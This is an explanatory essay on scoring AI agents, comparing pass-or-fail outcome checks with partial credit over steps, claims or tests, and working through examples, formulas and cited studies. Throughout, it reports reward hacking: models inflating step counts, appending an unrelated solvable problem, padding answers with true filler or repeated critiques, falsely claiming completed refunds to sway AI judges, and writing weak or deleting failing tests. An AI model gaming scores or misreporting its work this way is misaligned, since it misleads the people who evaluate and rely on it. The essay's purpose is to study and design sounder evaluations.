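# Pass-or-fail scoring of final results versus partial credit for units of work

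## What is scored, and who decides the units

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act. It can search files, run commands, edit code or fill in web forms, and it usually takes many actions to finish a task. To score an agent, someone has to turn each long and often messy attempt into a number. Evaluators use scores to measure how good agents are, often on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a marking procedure. Developers also use scores to train models, by making behaviour that earned a high score more likely.

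One way to score an agent's work is to check the final result and record a pass or a fail. Another is to divide the work into units, score each unit and add up the scores. The choice matters because an agent can raise some scores without doing better work, and because a pass-or-fail score leaves out most of what happened during the attempt.

An agent's report can also differ from what it achieved. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript (the full record of an attempt, including the agent's messages and tool calls) from the outcome (the state of the environment when the attempt ends). A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Most agent benchmarks grade outcomes. The outcome check, which is the procedure that decides whether a final result counts as success, can be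 wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term outcome validity to mean that a positive result from the check indicates that the task actually succeeded.

### The booking program

Suppose an agent must repair a booking program that fails only on nights when the clocks change. The evaluator judges the repair with ten hidden tests, eight on ordinary bookings and two on clock changes.

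A test here is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A test suite is a collection of tests, and it is hidden if the agent cannot read it while working. Benchmarks that draw on real software repairs classify tests by whether they pass before and after the repair. *StatePortal* (2026) defines two kinds. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it checks what the repair had to change. A pass-to-pass test passes on both, and guards against a patch that fixes one thing by breaking another. The two clock-change tests are fail-to-pass and the eight ordinary ones are pass-to-pass.

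Of the three attempts, Attempt A changes nothing useful. Attempt B handles the clock changes correctly, but one mistake breaks six of the ordinary tests. Attempt C completes the task.

| Attempt | Ordinary tests passed (of 8) | Clock-change tests passed (of 2) | Pass rate | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |

In another attempt at the same job, the agent logs its own work. The log lists five steps, and a reviewer finds three correct, so the step score is 3/5, or 0.6.

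### What a score depends on, and how finely it records it

A unit is one item that a score counts, such as a step, a claim, a checkpoint or a test. Programmers use "unit test" more narrowly, for a test of a single function or class. A partition is the way work is divided into units. The booking suite divides correct behaviour into ten tests, and the log divides the agent's work into five steps.

If a suite has K tests and an attempt passes k of them, the attempt's pass rate is k/K. Its binary score is 1 when k = K and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines its two training rewards this way. The pass rate gives partial credit, meaning a score between 0 and 1 for an attempt that succeeds in part.

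Pass rate is the fraction of tests that a single attempt passes, while success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed completely. The two are easy to confuse when averaged over a benchmark. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) reported both in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, calling them "test case average" and "strict accuracy", on a test set of 5,000 programming problems. On the introductory problems, one model, GPT-Neo, passed 14.7% of the tests on average and fully solved 3.9% of the problems. They kept the test case average because models of the time solved so few problems that strict accuracy could hide improvement. They expected that later research might need only strict accuracy.

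*AixBench* (2022) argues for partial credit on more practical grounds. A program that passes 90% of its tests already helps a developer, but all-or-nothing scoring gives it zero. The results also show that the choice of scoring can change a ranking. aiXcoder XL fully solved 86 of 175 tasks and GitHub's Copilot solved 81, yet Copilot had the higher average pass rate, 69.6% against 68.7%. The gaps are small enough to call a tie, but anyone reporting only one of the two scores would have ranked a different model first depending on which score they chose.

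How much a pass rate means depends on whether the tests fail separately. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark for writing code that fits into an existing project, has both kinds of average, and justifies partial credit on the ground that each test exercises a distinct use of the code. In Attempt B, by contrast, one mistake made six tests fail. Real test suites can fail all at once. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden fail-to-pass tests did so because the suite would not compile against the agent's code, often because of a missing name or a wrong parameter type.

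What a score depends on and how many values it can take are separate questions, though discussions of scoring often merge them. A score can depend on the final result or on the parts of the work that led to it. An end-to-end score depends only on the final result, but it can still give partial credit. The pass rate in the booking example is end-to-end because the tests run on the finished program and nothing in the agent's log can affect them, and itgives partial credit. "End-to-end" and "pass or fail" are often treated as synonyms because many well-known end-to-end scores are also binary.

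| | Two values | Many values |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on the final result** | All ten tests pass, or not | Fraction of the ten tests that pass |
| **Depends on the steps taken** | Every step in the log is correct, or not | Fraction of the logged steps that are correct |

Some benchmarks fit more than one row. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), agents operate a microscope, and the headline score for each run is binary. A run passes only if it satisfies every check for that test. Depending on the test, these checks include particular tool calls and time limits as well as a correct measurement, so an agent could produce the right measurement by an unexpected route and still score 0.

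Anthropic's guide recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. It also recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. In its example, a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, should score above one that fails immediately. The two recommendations are compatible, but the example puts them in slight tension because verifying a customer may leave no trace in the final state. An evaluator who wants to credit that step may have to look at the path.

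### Who draws the boundaries

Units of work are agent-chosen when their number and boundaries depend on how the person or system under assessment writes or divides the work. For example, a freelance writer paid a fixed fee per paragraph decides where each paragraph ends. Units are evaluator-fixed when the evaluator lists them before the attempt begins, like the entries on a driving examiner's preprinted marking sheet.

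The ten booking tests are evaluator-fixed and the five log entries are agent-chosen. Units are also agent-chosen under a rule such as "each new line is a step", which is common in scoring mathematical reasoning, because the model decides where to start a new line even though the evaluator wrote the rule. The same is true when the model marks its own steps with tags, as in the experiments of Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) in *ScalePRM*. One of the rewards there included the fraction of tagged steps that a second model judged correct, and the model trained with it learned to split simple operations into extra steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, conclude that the field has no principled method for deciding where one step of reasoning ends and the next begins. In code, scoring every line adds noise and separates statements from their context,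 while scoring whole functions loses much of the detail that made step scoring attractive.

Coding agents also commonly write their own tests and stop when those pass, so a report that all tests pass means little unless the reader knows who wrote them. In *FeatureArc*, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests.

When the evaluator fixes the units in advance, the agent cannot choose their weights, but the division into units is still not neutral. The booking suite has eight ordinary tests and two on clock changes, so ordinary bookings account for four-fifths of the pass rate. Suppose attempt A passes all the ordinary tests and neither clock-change test, while attempt B passes two ordinary tests and both clock-change tests. A's pass rate is 0.8 and B's is 0.4. If the evaluator instead gave each group half the marks, A would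 score 0.5 and B 0.625, so their order would reverse with no change to either program.

### Scores that train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more probable. The model does not need to see a correct solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set layout, without constraining the content of its reasoning. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Any of the scores in the booking example could also serve as a reward, and the model can then learn to exploit a flaw that would only mislead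 readers in a benchmark table.

A reward of 0.8 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used answer, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares each with the rest of its group. The advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

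A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If A, B and C form a group and the reward is the pass rate, the mean reward is 0.73 and the differences from it are +0.07, −0.33 and +0.27. With binary rewards, the mean is 0.33 and the differences are −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the group contributes nothing to the update, even if every attempt was wrong.

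A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean from the reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats that division as the step that changes what the training optimises. The division matters most for graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The quality gap is ten times as large in the first group, but after the division both groups have advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

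Developers train a process reward model to judge each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model judges only the whole. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual training data as solutions in which each step is labelled correct, neutral or incorrect, with the label attached at a boundary such as a line break. The label applies to the step itself and need not indicate whether the solution is heading towards the right answer. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as a function that cuts an attempt into consecutive pieces and assigns a reward to each, which makes an outcome reward model the case with one piece. Since this definition includes the cutting, the question of who chooses the units arises here as well. A process reward model could replace the reviewer who marked three of the five log entries correct.

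### What each score gets wrong in the example

The pass rate is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, although A did nothing useful and B contains the repair that the job called for. A's 0.8 is the score the broken program had before anyone touched it. In the group of three, A has a small positive advantage, so training on the pass rate would make doing nothing slightly more likely. Li and colleagues found a real case of the same kind. The task was to compute, for every cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. A brute-force program built up enormous integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, so it received a larger advantage than a flawed program that passed fewer tests but was closer to a correct solution. Ranking A above B still makes some sense for a business, because installing B would break most of its ordinary bookings, while A would leave it no worse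 off than before.

The binary score avoids rewarding A but gives B the same 0. It doesn't distinguish an attempt that never found the fault from one that fixed it and then made a single mistake elsewhere. A program that passed nine of the ten tests would also get 0.

The step score of 0.6 does not show whether the program can now take a booking on a night when the clocks change. The three correct steps might be opening the right file, reading it and running the existing tests, while the diagnosis and the repair were wrong. Each step counts for a fifth of the score, regardless of its importance, only because the agent happened to write down five steps.

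## How a count of units is inflated

The agent that logged five steps, three of them correct, scored 0.6. If it had split one of the correct steps into six smaller ones, it would have scored 0.8 for the same work, because eight of its ten steps would have been correct.

### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose k of n units are correct. Splitting one correct unit into m correct pieces takes away one unit and adds m, so the number correct and the total both rise by m − 1:

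k/n → (k + m − 1)/(n + m − 1)

With k = 3, n = 5 and m = 6, this gives 8/10. The number of wrong units, n − k, stays the same, so the new score equals 1 − (n − k)/(n + m − 1). Two wrong steps lower the log's score by 0.4 when it has five steps, by 0.2 when it has ten and by 0.1 when it has twenty. The agent can bring the score as close to 1 as it likes by splitting further. Splitting doesn't change the score if every unit is already correct.

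The formula also applies when a wrong unit is split into m pieces and only one of them is wrong. This case is probably more common, since a faulty calculation usually has several correct lines around the mistake. If a marker fails a whole step for one mistake, the agent gets a higher score by putting the mistake in a separate step.

Other scoring rules respond differently to the same rewriting:

| Scoring rule | Log as written (3 of 5) | One correct step written as six (8 of 10) | Two wrong steps merged (3 of 4) | Two wrong steps left out (3 of 3) |
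|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of steps correct | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| +1 for each correct step | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| +1 for each correct step, −1 for each wrong one | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 if every step is correct, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A score that sums marks over units has no upper limit. If a correct unit adds *a* marks and a wrong one subtracts *b*, an extra unit with probability *p* of being correct changes the score by *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. This is positive when *p* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). With no penalty, any unit with some chance of being right is worth adding. If units can only lose marks, the best attempt includes as few units as possible.

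When the score is an average over units, adding a unit helps only if it is more likely to be correct than the average so far. An agent averaging 0.6 therefore gains by leaving out any unit it is less than 60% sure of. Requiring every unit to be correct creates a stronger incentive to submit fewer units. If each unit is independently correct 95% of the time, an attempt with five units passes 77% of the time and one with ten passes 60% of the time. Splitting a correct step into smaller ones would not change a perfect marker's verdict, but a marker that wrongly rejects one correct step in twenty would fail the longer log more often.

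### Step rewards in training

Rahman and colleagues saw both splitting and merging in the ScalePRM experiments. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on 113,000 worked solutions to put each step between tags. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with sixteen attempts at each. A process reward model with 14 billion parameters judged the solutions without access to the correct answers. It wrote a short explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution.

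One of the rewards combined the two kinds of verdict:

reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · verdict

Here k/n is the fraction of steps the judge accepted, and the verdict is 1 if the judge accepted the whole solution and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted solution earned 0. During training, the reward and the average number of steps rose together.

One problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The longer solution uses separate steps for remarks such as the observation that 97 "is another number in base b". Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one makes a mistake that the shorter one doesn't. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it. If the judge caught this mistake, the reward would fall by 0.4/39, or about 0.01.

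GRPO can magnify the small gain from splitting steps. A failed solution earns 0.358 with 17 of 19 steps correct and 0.379 with 37 of 39 correct. When the judge rejects all sixteen attempts at a problem, their rewards differ only because of the fraction of steps that are correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so a difference of 0.02 can become as large an advantage as success earns over failure on another problem.

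A second design, Selective Advantage, doesn't use a step fraction. It reinforces the steps marked correct in attempts with an above-average verdict, discourages the steps marked wrong in attempts with a below-average verdict, and ignores the rest. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the solutions grew even more than under the first reward. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the judge finding few errors in very long solutions. Under the formula, a failed attempt gets no penalty if the judge marks none of its steps wrong. Splitting a solution into more steps can therefore be rewarded because the judge misses errors, as well as because the fraction changes.

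A third design, Global Step-Reward, produced the opposite behaviour. In a solution with K steps, each step earned +1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong. The algorithm normalised each step's reward by subtracting the mean step reward μ across all attempts at the problem and dividing by the standard deviation σ. It then credited each step with the sum of these normalised rewards from that step onwards. For the first step of a fully correct solution, the sum is (1 − Kμ)/σ, so each additional step lowers it when μ is positive. If μ is 0.1, a solution in ten correct steps gets 0 and the same solution in one step gets 0.9/σ. The step reward had only a fifth of the weight and the verdict had the rest, but the model trained without a step penalty still learned to put its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags.

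Selective Advantage averaged 44.0% across three test sets (MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American competition), compared with 41.19% for Global Step-Reward and 41.13% for the judge's verdict alone. The first two figures presumably come from versions with a penalty on the number of steps. Training on known correct answers raised the average from 29.67% to 38%. The reward with the 0.4 · k/n term, which adds the step fraction to the verdict, did worst of the four designs that used this judge, so it did worse than the verdict alone. The gap between 41.19% and 41.13% is too small to be meaningful, because an AIME paper has only 30 problems and a single problem moves the average by about 1.1 points.

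In early runs, Rahman and colleagues placed no restrictions on the format, and the model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. On a problem about a woman's walking speed and the time she spent in a coffee shop, the model answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received the full reward of 1.0. With the two judges that checked each step, training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test sets fell to nearly zero. A judge trained to give only a final verdict also failed, but not until about step 400. Rahman and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring exactly one answer and allowing no text after it.

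### Facts that are true and worthless

Scores for factual accuracy count claims in much the same way. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed the measure on which much later work builds. It breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen source such as Wikipedia supports, with every fact weighted equally. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%. There was good reason to count facts separately, because about 40% of the sentences in those biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on a whole biography, or even on a sentence, would have hidden large differences in quality.

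Min and colleagues warned that the measure captures precision (how much of what a model wrote is right) but not recall (how much of what it should have written is there). A model can score higher by writing fewer facts or declining to answer, since refusals do not count. Their human annotators could at least mark a fact as irrelevant, and their published percentages imply that such facts lowered the score. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported" and 14.2% were refusals. Dividing 50.0 by the remaining 85.8, which includes the irrelevant facts, gives 58.3%.

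Precision can also rise when a model writes more. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is a human would score 100%. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious facts or repetition. Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, its obvious ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with obvious facts, well above the score for Mistral's ordinary, more informative biographies.

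Core counters this inflation by selecting which claims may count before anyone checks them. It first tests whether the claims follow from the sentences they came from. It then removes repetition by forbidding any pair in which one claim implies the other. Each remaining claim c gets a weight of −log P(c | H), where H is a list of statements true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists or is famous, and P is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is given that list. An obvious claim has a probability near 1 and therefore a weight near 0. Core keeps the permitted set with the largest total weight.

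The weights also keep Core from always choosing the finest division of a sentence. If every claim weighed the same, the finest division would win because more claims would add up to a larger total. With the weights, Core keeps a whole claim in place of its two parts whenever P(whole) is less than P(part 1) × P(part 2). For example, a model with no information about how a coin landed might write that it landed both heads and tails. If the whole claim and its two parts were all counted, the answer could get credit for the part that happens to be true. Core keeps only the whole claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

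| Biographies, scored with FActScore | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.35% |

In this domain, Core restores the sensible order and lowers the scores of honest text only slightly. The drop was larger for medical answers, where scores for ordinary responses fell from 83.4% to 71.3% under a related measure that checks claims by web search. *MedScore* (2025), a study of medical answers, found that Core discarded valid and invalid claims at the same rate, 40% on one dataset and 52% on another. A second model splits the assessed model's text into claims, and its errors also enter the denominator. In a small hand check of three chatbot responses, *MedScore* judged 81.3% of the claims extracted by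 FActScore's method to be faulty.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) instead weights claims by their importance. This at least avoids giving a person's profession the same credit as the fact that he exists.

Even cruder padding can raise scores on some automatic measures. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added sentences with no factual content to summaries. On most of the specialised measures they tested, this raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one hand-picked example, adding a sentence that vouched for the summary raised its score from 0.33 to 0.76. Dilution cannot fully explain this, because the empty phrases also scored well on their own. Scores from a general language model prompted to judge consistency barely changed.

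### When claims become a reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards based on VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that checks claims against web search results. They also had a stronger model compare the trained model's answers with the original model's to check whether the trained model was still helpful.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the untrained model |
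|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward that counts supported claims scores best in the first two columns, but the model trained on it gave the least helpful answers. It padded them with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A small bonus for beating the untrained model's answer fixed most of the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave the count of supported claims ten times more weight, the win rate dropped below 50% again even with the bonus.

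One worry about a precision reward was that it would make answers shorter, since one true fact is much easier to produce than fifty. But under one such reward the number of supported claims rose, possibly because its formula adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A single true claim therefore earns 1/2, while fifty true claims earn 50/51. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this term favours answers with more claims when precision is the same.

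Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods of training for factuality, including Chen and colleagues', and compared them on one base model. Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but irrelevant to the question. This confirms that the loophole exists, although the model doesn't seem to have exploited it much. About 36% of the model's biographies contained filler, which is at the low end for the methods that produced long answers, and the reproduction used only a tenth of the original training steps. Removing claims that a filter marked as irrelevant lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual questions. Those drops are upper limits, because a human check found that only 55% of the removed claims were irrelevant.

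In the same comparison, a method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374 compared with 0.351 for the untrained model, but it left out most of the units. Its answers averaged 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model, because its training had favoured very short answers.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with a continuous VeriScore reward and with a binary reward that penalises any factual inconsistency. It describes the binary reward as sparse but robust. Padding with true claims gains nothing under such a rule, though by the earlier arithmetic a shorter answer is still safer. Some rewards still average over claims. The reward in *FARCA* (2026) includes an average over the checkable facts in the model's reasoning, and the number of those facts depends on what the model writes. It also includes a separate +1 or −1 for the final answer,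 so a model that pads its reasoning still loses a point if that answer is wrong.

### The repeated critiques

Models that judge other models can inflate their scores too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to compare two responses, critique them and choose the better one. When only the right choice was rewarded, a model could too easily earn the reward by guessing. Among existing models of this kind, 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore added credit for critiques that matched those of human reviewers.

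The match was first measured by recall, the share of the human points that the model's critiques covered. Recall does not penalize wrong or trivial critiques, and the model learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. F1 then replaced recall as the measure. It combines recall with precision (here, the share of the model's critiques that match a human point), so it should discourage excess. But late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and the credit for critiques rose while the reward for choosing the better response fell.

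Repetition can inflate F1. Suppose the human reviewer made two points and the model writes four critiques, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model writes the matching critique five more times and the scorer counts each copy, six of nine critiques match. Precision rises to 2/3, recall stays at 1/2 and F1 becomes 0.57. This system gave all-or-nothing credit with a threshold of 0.5, so the copies would earn full credit instead of none. The change from 1/4 to 6/9 follows the splitting formula, with k = 1, n = 4 and m = 6. To counter repetition, Wang and colleagues instructed the model that compares the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

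### What the scored system controls

In nearly all of these cases, the system being scored controls the denominator of its score, the number of terms summed to produce it, or both. When the score is the fraction of steps or claims that are correct, the system controls both, so it can add easy units or leave out doubtful ones. Recall fixes the denominator at the number of human points, but the model could still write any number of critiques in the hope of a match. Under Global Step-Reward, the number of steps determined both the size of each step's reward and how many rewards were summed.

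Fixing the denominator only partly prevents inflation. Some factuality measures divide the number of supported claims by a constant K and cap the result at 1. An answer can still reach K by repeating a claim or adding obvious ones. The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing it could move the combined score by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

The appended matrix problem does not fit the pattern, because the reward in that case did not count units. The model instead controlled which problem the judge marked.

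## Why an end-to-end score resists unit inflation, and where that ends

Splitting one step of the log into six raised the step score from 0.6 to 0.8. It would have done nothing to a score based on the ten hidden tests, because those tests run on the repaired program, and the program is the same whichever log comes with it. The argument for end-to-end scoring generalises from this case:

- The score depends only on the final result.
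- Dividing or describing the work differently doesn't change the final result.
- Someone other than the agent fixed the success condition before the attempt began.
- Therefore the agent can't change its score by redividing its work.

Suppose an attempt leaves a record t and a final result o, and the evaluator computes f(o) with a function f that doesn't depend on t or on anything else the agent chooses. Rewriting the record turns (t, o) into (t′, o), so f(o) stays the same, whether f takes two values or many. This applies only when the description changes and the result doesn't. If writing a more detailed log helps an agent notice a mistake, the program improves and the score rightly rises.

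The conclusion follows from the premises, but many scores described as outcome-based don't satisfy all of them.

### Graders that read the agent's account

Some outcomes are hard to check with a program, so evaluators often give a language model the record of an attempt and ask whether the task succeeded. The verdict may be a simple yes or no, but it depends on what the agent wrote.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well AI judges can detect an agent's false claims of success. Most of the data came from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that gives a reward of 1 only if the final state of the environment (the bookings, refunds and so on) matches the specification. Of 1,730 failed conversations, 616 ended with the agent claiming success, for example by announcing a refund it had never issued. Advani asked five models to tell these false successes from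 real ones, using several kinds of prompt. Each judge's score was the chance that it found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification.

The judges seem to have relied on tone. Their completion scores, from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent confidently claimed completion than when it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. In a preliminary test, rewriting the closing messages of admitted failures in a confident style flipped about 20 to 25% of the judges' verdicts, but it could not have changed any τ²-bench reward.

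Removing the prose didn't solve the problem. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated personal apps, judges that saw only the agent's sequence of calls to the apps scored at most 0.54 at telling false claims of success from admitted failures. Advani found that they treated long sequences as evidence of success, whether or not any call had changed anything. The agent decides how many calls to make, so a score from such a judge depends partly on units the agent chooses, even though it looks like a pass-or-fail score.

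Sometimes the final result is itself text, so describing the work differently does change it. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, graded 2% of its airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by searching the agent's reply for a required string. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that copies the entire database into its reply passes all of these tasks. They found a similar gap in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where the string matching ignores extra material in the answer. These checks are binary and depend only on the final answer, but the agent can include as many candidate answers in it as it likes.

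### Conditions that the agent helps to set

An agent that writes its own tests partly decides what counts as success. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) compared agents' own tests with hidden ones in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests ran after every request, and the agents never learned the results.

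The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a clean test run hardly made success more likely. Submissions made after a clean run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and accounted for 59% of the failures.

Weak tests would explain this. A standard measure of a test suite's strength is its mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults it detects. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), most agents wrote valid tests, but even the best agent, Claude Opus 5, had a mutation score of only 55.5%. A program can therefore pass all its author's tests and still contain many of the faults that a test suite should catch.

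The agent also decides how many tests to write. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude wrote 503 tests on average, Cursor 210 and Codex 58. Their mutation scores, the share of faults their tests caught, were 75%, 65% and 55%. The human-written suites averaged 752 tests and caught 57% of the faults, about the same as Codex's 58 tests. Longer suites caught more faults among the three agents, but *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that better models wrote fewer tests and aimed them more precisely at the gaps. However many tests there are, requiring all of them to pass doesn't help, since the agent can delete a failing test or never write it.

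Negotiation is a milder case. Anthropic built a system for developing whole applications in which one model writes the code and another evaluates it. Before each stage, the coding model proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the two models exchange drafts until they agree. For one stage of building a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. The coding model can't adjust the criteria afterwards to fit what it has built, because they are settled before it writes the code, but it does help write them.

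This arrangement suits its purpose of turning a loose product description into something testable, but it makes a poor score for comparing agents. Two runs from the same prompt can end up with different criteria, and the run with the easier ones is more likely to pass. The evaluating model, which helped negotiate the criteria, was also too lenient at first. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them and approved the work.

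The most extreme case is a training reward that comes entirely from the model's own answers. Under majority voting, the model answers a question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and each attempt that gave it earns the reward. This check is binary and depends only on final answers, but a model that gives the same answer every time earns full reward whether or not the answer is correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that with long training, the reward jumped, accuracy collapsed, and the model ended up writing essentially random text followed by one stock answer, almost regardless of the question.

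Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models already specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting. A general model trained on science questions improved at first but collapsed after 500 training steps.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward depended on an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the trained model had learned to get favorable answers with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

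### When whole tasks become the units

The argument above applies to one attempt at one task. Evaluators usually report an average over many tasks or attempts. If the agent influences which ones enter the average, unit inflation is possible again, with whole tasks as the units.

Suppose a company measures a support agent by the share of tickets it resolves, and a perfect check decides whether each ticket is resolved. The agent resolves three of five. If it can refile one of the resolved tickets as six smaller ones, its rate rises to eight out of ten, the same as in the log. The check doesn't prevent this, even though it is end-to-end and binary for each ticket.

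An agent can also raise its success rate by skipping hard tasks, if skipped tasks aren't counted. Suppose it has a 90% chance of solving each of four tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of six others. Its expected success rate is 42% if it attempts all ten, and 90% if it attempts only the easy four. Counting skipped tasks as failures lowers the second figure to 36%, so the agent scores higher by attempting everything. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, makes the general point in a review of capability metrics that if an agent may abstain, the evaluation has to consider how much it attempted as well as its success rate on the answers it gives.

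FActScore leaves refusals out of its average. Min and colleagues reported scores of 58.3% for ChatGPT and 42.5% for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that almost never refused. If refusals count as zero, the scores fall to 50.0% and 42.3%, and the gap between the models shrinks from about 16 points to 8. Whether a refusal should count as zero is debatable, since declining to write about an obscure person is better than making up a biography.

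Cuadron and Gupta closed this loophole by counting any attempt without a final graded state as a failure. This lowered the agents' scores only slightly. GLM-5.3-Flash, which had more such attempts than most, completed 51.1% of chains on its first attempts and would have scored 52.4% with those attempts excluded. The ScalePRM model that appended an easy problem to its solution also chose its own task, but did so within a single attempt.

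The number of submissions works in a similar way. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, define pass@k as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic contrasts pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

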